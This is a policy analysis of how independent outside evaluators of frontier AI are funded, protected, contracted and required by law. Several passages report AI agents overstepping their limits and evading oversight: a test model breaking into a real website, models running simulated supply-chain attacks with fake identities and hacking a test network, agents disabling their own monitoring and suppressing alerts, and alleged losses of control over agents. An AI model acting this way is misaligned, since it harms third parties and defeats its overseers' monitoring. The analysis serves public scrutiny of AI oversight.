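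AEF-1 applies to single evaluations, while the Forum's open letter of September 2026 covers the longer relationships that develop when evaluators work inside a company. AEF-1 bars companies from owning or governing evaluators and from tying payment to results, and these bans are fairly simple to apply.

The letter's call for funding that would continue after an unflattering result is harder to meet, because an evaluator needs savings or other income. The Forum could make this condition easier to check by asking evaluators to show that they could operate without the vendor's money for a set period, such as a year.

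Some evaluators have also adopted their own rules. METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. This is more flexible than AEF-1's rule on shares, and it can cover personal relationships, which vary too much for a single rule. But it leaves more to METR's judgement, since METR decides whether mitigation is possible, and a reader who disagrees has no obvious place to appeal.

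METR has a firm rule against taking money from AI companies. Its published principles for working with them seem more negotiable, because the terms it accepts vary. The companies in its Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public text, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report.

Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company cannot quote its findings out of context. It publishes corrections too, including when its opinion has changed. These protections depend on the contract allowing the evaluator to publish, so the evaluator has to secure that right before starting work.

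Voluntary standards leave a vendor free to hire an evaluator who ignores them. Customers and insurers could discourage this by disregarding evaluations that fall short of AEF-1, and regulators could go further. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should have to be when they assess the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's code of practice. Evaluators' own standards would be an obvious place to start, but the Commission should also listen to people who don't work for evaluators.

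### Safe harbours and whistleblowing

Legal risk is greatest for researchers who have no agreement with the company. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help a stalker may have to break the terms of service. The company could sue or close the researcher's account, which is quicker and can end the project just as effectively.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith or suspend their accounts. It suggests that companies could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or offer an appeal with reasons when they close an account. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, reported that experts at a workshop run by Stanford, MIT and Princeton also called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

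Much of a researcher's independence depends on who decides whether they acted in good faith. If the vendor decides, it could tolerate polite criticism but claim that a test with embarrassing results broke the rules. An outside body could decide more fairly, particularly if it had approved the method before the test began. Vendors also have a legitimate concern, since a criminal trying to get past a model's safeguards can easily claim to be a researcher.

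Evaluators with a contract can have the protection written into it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the agreement list the activities it protects and say when the protection ends. Evaluators would then know they could test aggressively within the agreed scope and methods. The clause would also give the vendor some security, because an evaluator that accessed unrelated systems would lose its protection.

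But a vendor can waive only its own claims. When a model in Irregular's test broke into a real website, a promise from OpenAI not to sue would not have stopped the website's owner from suing Irregular, or a prosecutor from investigating. Insurance or a promise from the vendor to cover the evaluator's legal costs would help more. Brundage and colleagues favour safe harbours that protect only auditors who follow established good practice, partly to avoid a liability gap. If the law protected evaluators from all claims, an innocent website owner might have nobody to sue.

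An evaluator's contract may forbid it to publish its findings or even discuss them with outsiders. This could apply even if the evaluator found that a vendor's agents can disable their own monitoring and the vendor refused to fix the problem. Whistleblower laws can override such clauses for reports to the authorities, but they are often written to protect employees, and an evaluator embedded at the vendor is usually employed by another organisation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, protects certain employees who deal with critical safety risks, but it may not cover an embedded evaluator who does similar work.

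Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements expressly preserve evaluators' existing whistleblowing rights. This would reassure evaluators who were unsure what they had signed away, but it wouldn't give them new rights. A stronger clause would name a regulator to whom evaluators could always report a serious danger. AI companies may want notice first so that they can protect sensitive information. A day or two of notice would often be reasonable, but a long review would let the company delay an urgent warning.

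Courts can also force an evaluator to disclose its records. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator notify the vendor when the law allows, so that they can ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Without an agreed procedure, cautious evaluators may keep fewer notes or use vaguer language. That would make a lawsuit less damaging for the vendor but the evaluator's findings harder to defend.

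### A small social and intellectual circle

Rules about shares and contracts do not address the broader criticism that evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to the same small community. Even a scrupulously honest evaluator could find a former colleague's explanation more convincing than a stranger would.

The overlap extends to the people who write the standards. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reported that former OpenAI employees founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to set standards for AI audits. AVERI's Miles Brundage led the proposal for frontier AI auditing, whose other contributors included staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI. It listed Conrad Stosz, the lead author of AEF-1, under Transluce, which later became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. In many respects, the standards require more than companies have so far agreed to. But people outside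 this group had less influence over them, and evaluators have an interest in standards they can already meet.

Shared beliefs may affect what evaluators examine more than what they conclude. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the field could suffer "ideological capture" and criticize current plans for concentrating on catastrophic risks at frontier companies. An evaluator deeply worried about rogue AI agents may scrutinize a company's monitoring closely but never think to ask how its chatbot treats people applying for benefits. A conflict-of-interest rule would not catch this, because the evaluator gains nothing from the omission.

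Charnock and colleagues reply that excluding everyone with ties to frontier companies would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the necessary expertise. They are right about the most technical work. The METR and Redwood staff who tested OpenAI's monitoring needed to understand how AI agents behave and how engineers build systems to control them. Many people with that knowledge learned it at an AI company or alongside people who worked at one.

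The shortage of qualified evaluators is a weaker excuse for ignoring specific conflicts of interest than for hiring former AI company staff. An organisation can employ people who used to work at OpenAI and still keep a researcher from evaluating a team led by their spouse. It can also add people with other backgrounds to its teams. An experienced bank examiner, for example, may not know how to train a language model but will probably notice when a manager avoids a question or a log is missing a week of entries.

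Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their proposed fund on training, shared methods and grants for new entrants, which could enlarge the pool of evaluators. They also want evaluators to state the value judgements behind their work and record the evidence for each finding. Someone with different beliefs could then challenge the reasoning without guessing at the evaluator's motives. This would work well if the evidence was public, but much less well if the vendor had redacted it.

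### The next invitation

An evaluator with a secure income, no shares, strict rules on future jobs and good legal protection could still need the vendor's permission to do another evaluation. The pressure this creates is the hardest to remove because it comes from the access that makes the work valuable. Adan and colleagues cite research in which Meredith Whittaker argued that academics who rely on industry's infrastructure can feel pressure to avoid certain findings even when nobody censors them.

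METR's admission that it had tried to stay on good terms with companies fits this argument. Its later relations with Anthropic are more encouraging. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic continued to give it access. By early November, METR had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, and METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company.

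This shows that a vendor will sometimes invite a critic back. It is weaker evidence about evaluators in general, because METR is the best-known organisation in the field and Anthropic would have attracted bad publicity by dropping it. A vendor could drop a small evaluator without anyone noticing. Outsiders also cannot tell whether METR would have written a harsher report if it had not needed to be invited back.

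Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators without control over infrastructure, such as the models, computers and funding, were at most partly independent, even if they controlled the design of the test. This finding follows partly from the paper's definition, which counts evaluators as independent only if they can continue without the approval of whoever supplies these resources. The definition is sensible, because an evaluator has limited freedom to choose its questions if choosing the wrong one could end its access the following year.

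Longer access agreements would help protect evaluators' independence. A company could promise access for three years and list the only grounds for ending it early, such as a leak or a serious security breach. The evaluator could then publish a harsh report in the first year without risking its access in the second, though that risk would return as renewal approached.

Under a fixed term with no renewal, an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the vendor in its final year. Similarly, EU law generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. AI has too few evaluators for this to work nearly as well. An organisation that finished its term at Anthropic would probably want to work next at Google or OpenAI, whose managers would have read what it wrote about Anthropic.

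Evaluators could also all agree to refuse terms that fall below AEF-1, so that a vendor could not punish one of them by hiring a more compliant rival. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement for this reason. Such an agreement would be hard to maintain because every evaluator would have to turn down work it wanted, and a large consulting firm outside the agreement could accept the job.

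A pooled fund would stop companies from choosing their own evaluators, but if the scheme were voluntary, a company that disliked the chosen evaluator could withdraw. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose requiring companies to share the information that evaluators need. They would also let an evaluator report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding documents. Evaluators could start reporting this finding now. For example, an evaluator could write "Anthropic did not show us enough to judge its monitoring", so that customers would know about the refusal and could judge it for themselves.

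Only a legal duty to admit evaluators would remove the need for the developer's consent. Illinois will require large developers to "retain" an independent auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues. These developers will not be able to refuse an audit altogether, but they may still be able to change auditors from one year to the next.

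## Agreements with government testers and audits required by law

Governments could require AI companies to admit evaluators, but so far they have mostly relied on voluntary agreements. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, get access to unreleased models because developers agree to share them. A few American states and the European Union now have laws that provide for outside evaluation, but a company can usually choose its evaluator, and some of the laws let it go without one.

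### How a government tester differs from a private one

Taxpayers pay for the government institutes, so a company cannot cut their income by hiring a different tester. But companies can influence the politicians who control an institute's budget. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that in 2025, people who ran or invested in AI companies gave some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million. Nothing suggests that the gift affected a test of an OpenAI model, but CAISI answers to Trump, whose allies accepted the money. METR's policy would bar it from taking money from Brockman.

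Government testers can also use classified information, which private organisations generally cannot hold. A tester may need it to judge whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons would work. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

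Secrecy rules are also stricter for government testers. A US federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. The government can also classify a finding, and then nobody can publish it, even if the company would have agreed. A private evaluator's report may include a note that the company removed something, but the public may never learn that a classified test took place.

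Neither CAISI nor the UK institute can order a company to hand over a model. A private tester with a signed contract can have more power to get access than a government tester, because it can at least try to enforce the contract.

### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British partner.

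Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, says the memoranda are not legally binding. The institute therefore probably could not have sued OpenAI for withholding its next model.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, which many private evaluators struggle to get.

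The renegotiation shows that a change of government can change what a state institute tests for. In 2024 the institute said its purpose was to advance the science of AI safety across a range of risks. The 2026 announcement puts national security first and says the agreements also help the government understand international competition in AI. A tester with those priorities will probably spend more time testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack than whether it gives bad advice to a depressed teenager.

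Companies have fixed faults that government testers found. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI said its work with CAISI and the UK institute had led to concrete improvements in its systems. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But the agreements let the company decide whether to make such fixes, which NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". NIST's announcement gave the number of evaluations but didn't list the models or the findings, so the public cannot tell how often a company ignored CAISI's advice.

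### The NIST consortium

According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company also belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which NIST leads. The consortium had more than 200 members when it began in February 2024. Its member companies, universities and nonprofits work together on guidelines and measurement methods. Membership does not show that the government has tested a company's products, though customers could easily think it does.

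An organisation joins by offering something useful, such as expertise, data or models, and signing a cooperative research and development agreement. This standard federal contract lets the government contribute staff and facilities but not money. The agency must protect the trade secrets it receives from its partners, and it can withhold some joint results from the public for up to five years.

Those terms are reasonable for joint research on how to test AI, but they are not an agreement to be tested, which is why OpenAI has a separate arrangement with CAISI. The terms also give NIST control over the research agenda. In March 2025, NIST sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". Members could object or leave, but a company that wanted to help write federal guidance had a strong reason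 to sign.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order also told federal agencies to develop tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set up a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order states that it creates no licensing or approval requirement. A company can therefore decline the test, or take it and release the model whatever the result.

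According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are powerful enough to count. The order gives CAISI no role, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Commerce Department declined to answer questions about this. The NSA has more hacking experience than CAISI, so it may well be better at judging cyber abilities. But it also breaks into foreign systems, and may want to use a technique that a model discovers instead of telling the owners of the vulnerable software. It also tends to publish less than a standards agency.

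The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Large developers attended a White House briefing on August 4. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

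Some details of a security review, such as the test questions, should stay secret. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the basic terms, such as how long the government may keep a model, which agencies may use it and whether the company may discuss the result. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with private evaluators, so outsiders can read more about those contracts than about the government's framework.

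### The White House and the British testers

The UK set up its institute in 2023. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Its access to American models now depends on the US government as well as on the developers' consent.

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

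Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model. OpenAI declined to comment.

The American argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to share before anyone has fixed them, and each additional copy is another that could be stolen. Delaying access by a few days would do little harm.

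A longer delay could leave the UK institute too little time to test a model before launch. Suppose a company gives a model to the US government 30 days before launch, and the review takes 25 days. That would leave five days for the institute to test the model and report any flaws, and for the company to fix them. If the review took all 30 days, the institute could not start testing until the public had the model, and the company would launch without a second opinion from specialists who might look for different problems.

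Anthropic could legally have refused the White House's request. But Bloomberg reported that the government had earlier blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so Anthropic had good reason to think that an order might follow. The British institute is publicly funded and has no commercial tie to Anthropic, but it still could not get the model. This was also a change from 2024, when the American institute had planned to work closely with its British partner on feedback to the same two companies.

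### What the UK institute published

Despite the request, the institute published unfavorable results about OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 29 that the model had created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, a hacker corrupts software that other people will later install.

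The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute built the network without the deliberate weakness that many hacking tests contain and had its security design reviewed, so a model had to find its own way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

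The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended. A criminal using the public version would face more obstacles, and a company with alert staff might catch an attack within five hours. Even so, a $50 attack is cheap enough to repeat against thousands of companies. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A private evaluator with the same results could not have issued official advice to the whole country.

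The December results are good evidence that the institute can publish alarming findings about a company whose cooperation it needs, but weaker evidence that it can contradict one, because they supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities. Proof that a model is very good at hacking can even help to sell it. Discussing the leading companies' warnings, a commentator told Axios that the companies have an economic incentive to publicize what their models can do. The September findings about fake identities would be less useful for marketing. The hardest test would be for the institute to report, over a company's objections, that the company's safeguards did not work as promised.

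The tests also show that British testers were still receiving OpenAI's new models after the White House's request, but not whether the US government had seen those models first.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

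Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that the companies agreed a frontier developer should have:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
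- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

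Each company will choose its own auditor. The September text requires an independent one, but the December statement requires only an "external auditor" and sets no standard for independence or skill. Anthropic might be able to name METR or Accenture, and OpenAI might be able to name one of the four organisations in its pilot, without changing their existing arrangements. The deadline could matter more for Nvidia or SpaceX if they have no comparable arrangement.

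The auditor's task is also vague. Under the September text it would assess whether the company's controls work, while under the December statement it would monitor "model safety", which could mean many things. Each company must also hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor may therefore start without standards to audit against, or help the company write them and then judge its own work.

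Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and nothing in the accord or the December dates requires a company to publish anything from the audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if the audit is never completed.

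A board committee could still do some good, because directors, unlike outside evaluators, can demand that the company fix problems. The committee's independence will vary between companies. At Meta, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the directors, so committee members who defied him could lose their seats at the next election.

### A standards body run by the companies

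Even a fully independent auditor has to apply somebody's standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to write such standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The plan fits the administration's preference for self-policing. The signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory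 organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and punishes those who break them.

FINRA would be a much stronger model than the one the three companies are reportedly planning. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. Most of its rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can also overturn its penalties. Without similar government oversight, the companies could set a standard they already met, and a company that disliked a rule could leave.

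A standard written by three competitors could still be stricter than one that any of them would adopt alone, since each could accept requirements that also applied to its rivals. But all three share an interest in cheap audits that rarely delay a launch. The authority could reduce this problem by giving evaluators, customers and independent scientists a majority of the votes on its rules.

It may also have competition from the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. Several sets of criteria could be useful if they covered different subjects, but if they overlapped, a company could look for the easiest one, as banks did with credit rating agencies.

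### Duties in law

The table compares four American state laws with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its sources are Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American legislation, the extracts from the Illinois and EU texts that Charnock and colleagues quote, and the EU code itself.

| Rule | Who must act | From when | Who picks and pays the evaluator | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
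| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audits from 2028 | The developer retains an auditor, who must be "competent" and "financially independent" | The audit covers compliance with the law. The developer publishes its safety framework |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want to be independent verification organisations | Designation by 2028 | The state designates them. A vendor decides whether to hire one | No vendor has to be evaluated |
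| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration by 2029 | Whoever commissions the audit | The state keeps a registry of auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody, since the pilot is voluntary | Law passed in May 2026 | The state approves up to five organisations | A company chooses whether to submit its system |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | EU duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | The developer | Evaluators get adequate access. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes summaries where necessary |

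Only Illinois and the EU code require a developer to bring in an evaluator. In both cases the developer chooses the evaluator and would normally pay it, as in the issuer-pays model. Kalkar and colleagues list no pooled fund in any of the American laws.

Illinois requires the auditor to be financially independent. This might rule out owning shares in the developer or selling it other services, but it cannot rule out all payments from the developer if the developer pays for the audit. A stricter reading would also limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer, which would exclude many small organisations but not a large consulting firm.

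The audit in Illinois may also be narrower than the public expects. The law requires a developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section that contains this requirement, and could do so by reading records, without testing a model.

If the audit measures each developer against its own framework, it could also reward modest promises. Suppose one developer promises to monitor all its internal AI agents and manages 95%. Another promises to monitor only "high-risk" agents, which make up 40% of its total, and monitors every one of those. The first developer fails the audit and the second passes, although the first monitors more than twice the share of its agents. The law would work better if the auditor also had to say whether the promises were adequate.

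Under California's SB 813, an organisation must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods before it can be designated an independent verification organisation. This should make it harder for a weak tester to pass for a good one. Vendors can still refuse to give evaluators access, though customers or insurers might begin to insist on a designated evaluator. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk.

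In Connecticut, a company that gets its system verified against the state's standards can receive "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a favourable report could help it in court. This may persuade companies to take part without a mandate. It also gives them a reason to pick the most lenient evaluator, if they can choose among the five approved organisations. The state could avoid this by assigning evaluators at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

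Congress is considering the FRONTIER AI Act, which would require very large developers to undergo assessments every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate federal draft would override some state AI laws, possibly including some of the duties above.

### The EU code and the Commission's own powers

The EU code is the most detailed of these rules. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, is binding. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

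Signatories to the code promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also use it if evaluators turned it down because it offered poor terms. The code discourages this a little by requiring the developer to explain why it had no evaluator to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

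After a model is on the market, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for research. That access includes the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, where these exist. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as users' private data. Under their policies on disclosing flaws, signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

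An evaluator who found a flaw in a released model through this EU scheme could publish within about six weeks, even if the developer disliked the report. OpenAI's published supplier terms, by contrast, require approval and set no deadline for it. The EU scheme's main weakness is that the developer still selects the evaluators and decides how many are adequate.

Unlike CAISI and the UK institute, the European Commission can require a developer that wants to sell its model in Europe to allow testing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission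 has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026.

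## What a company commits itself to, and what it can still refuse

An evaluator that finds a serious fault usually has to rely on the company to fix it. Under the voluntary agreements whose terms are public, no evaluator can order a repair or delay a launch. But a company that ignores a finding may have to explain itself later to a regulator or a court.

### Where a finding goes inside the company

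The table lists duties that an agreement could place on a company once it receives a report. Most come from Charnock and colleagues, who discuss how evaluators could escalate a serious concern.

| Duty | What it would require | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | The company decides for itself whether to act | METR's first assessment at Anthropic seems to have worked this way |
| Answer by a named executive | One senior person reviews the findings and oversees the response | Proposed. Anthropic already has a possible candidate, its Responsible Scaling Officer |
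| Referral to the board | Serious or unresolved findings go to directors or another oversight body | Promised in the White House accord, with first committee meetings planned by the end of January 2027 |
| Published response | The company says which recommendations it accepts, who will carry them out and by when | OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss |
| Retesting | The evaluator checks the repair | Proposed. METR had not checked OpenAI's monitoring repairs when it published its account |
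| Referral to government | The evaluator reports the gravest findings to an official body | Proposed for private evaluators |

In March 2026, Anthropic had no formal duty to fix the problems METR found, but this did little harm because the company wanted to fix them. Within a day, it fixed a bug that had left calls to subagents (helpers that an AI agent starts to do part of its work) unmonitored. METR's public report describes no process for handling a refusal. A company is more likely to refuse a repair that would disrupt its work, such as one that takes a model away from its researchers for a month.

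A named executive would make it harder for the team that built a faulty system to ignore a report about it. But the executive might play down a finding that threatened a launch, or lack the authority to act on it. A board can overrule managers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could take serious concerns to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. They do not specify how serious a finding must be to go that far. If the company sets that threshold, it can keep most findings from its directors.

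OpenAI came closest to a published response when it listed which of the gpt-oss reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had refused the others. This was a fairly easy case, because the recommendations were about an experiment. A company has more to lose when it has to admit a fault in a product its customers already use.

Deadlines for promised repairs would make such a response much more useful because customers could see whether the company met them, though its lawyers may resist setting deadlines for the same reason.

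Charnock and colleagues would reserve referral to government for exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The evaluator would then send officials a largely unredacted report. They accept that companies may be less willing to host evaluators who can do this, and that such a term will be hard to obtain while hosting is voluntary.

The US government has begun to ask for some of this information directly. In October 2026, the federal AI task force announced that companies must immediately report and remedy safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). This requirement might not cover a weakness that has not yet caused an incident.

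### Who can enforce an agreement

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If a company promised an evaluator six months of access to its monitoring logs and ended it after two, the evaluator could sue. But the evaluator's financial loss might be only a few months' wages, and judges are often reluctant to order unwilling parties to keep working together. A small nonprofit would also hesitate to sue a company it hoped to evaluate again.

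The company is in a stronger position than the evaluator. It can cut off the evaluator's account at once, and it can ask a court to stop the evaluator from revealing trade secrets.

American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit that outsider. A parent whose child used an unsafe chatbot would probably fail this test, even if the company had broken its agreement with an evaluator. The parent would have to rely on consumer law or a negligence claim.

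An agreement can give the evaluator a remedy that doesn't require going to court, such as the right to announce, without the company's approval, that the company withheld promised access. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its OpenAI pilot publicly.

Promises made outside a contract are harder still to enforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. The assessors can rely on the agreements they signed, but they would struggle to sue OpenAI over Altman's broader public pledge.

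### Public promises and consumer protection

A regulator can act on a misleading public statement without being a party to any contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can bring a case against a company for a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. State attorneys general have similar powers.

False statements about the present are the easiest to challenge. If a company advertises that outside experts test every model before release, but it released its last two models without those tests, the advertisement is false. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can honestly change its plans. A regulator would have a better case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after dropping it. Altman's pledge would be hard to challenge, since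 "employee-level" is vague and probably few people chose ChatGPT because of it.

California's suit against OpenAI shows how such claims can arise. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were insufficient and broke its own internal policies. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

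Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. California wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The total could depend heavily on how the court counts violations. For example, 10,000 violations by each of the two named defendants would bring $50 million in penalties.

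The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the state proves this, a court will still have to decide whether the shorter list misled anyone. A company that publishes only some of its incidents could reduce the risk of misleading people by saying that the list is incomplete.

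No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Candour also carries some legal risk. Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In a separate suit, four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair competition. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, so the nonprofits may have a harder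 case.

Anthropic has filed documents for a public sale of its shares. If a company's offering documents exaggerated how thoroughly outsiders had checked its models, investors who bought the shares could also sue.

### What investigators can demand to see

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are a kind of subpoena. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency can use these records to compare what a company knew with what it told customers. Curi also reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later. These demands begin an inquiry and are not a finding that either company broke the law.

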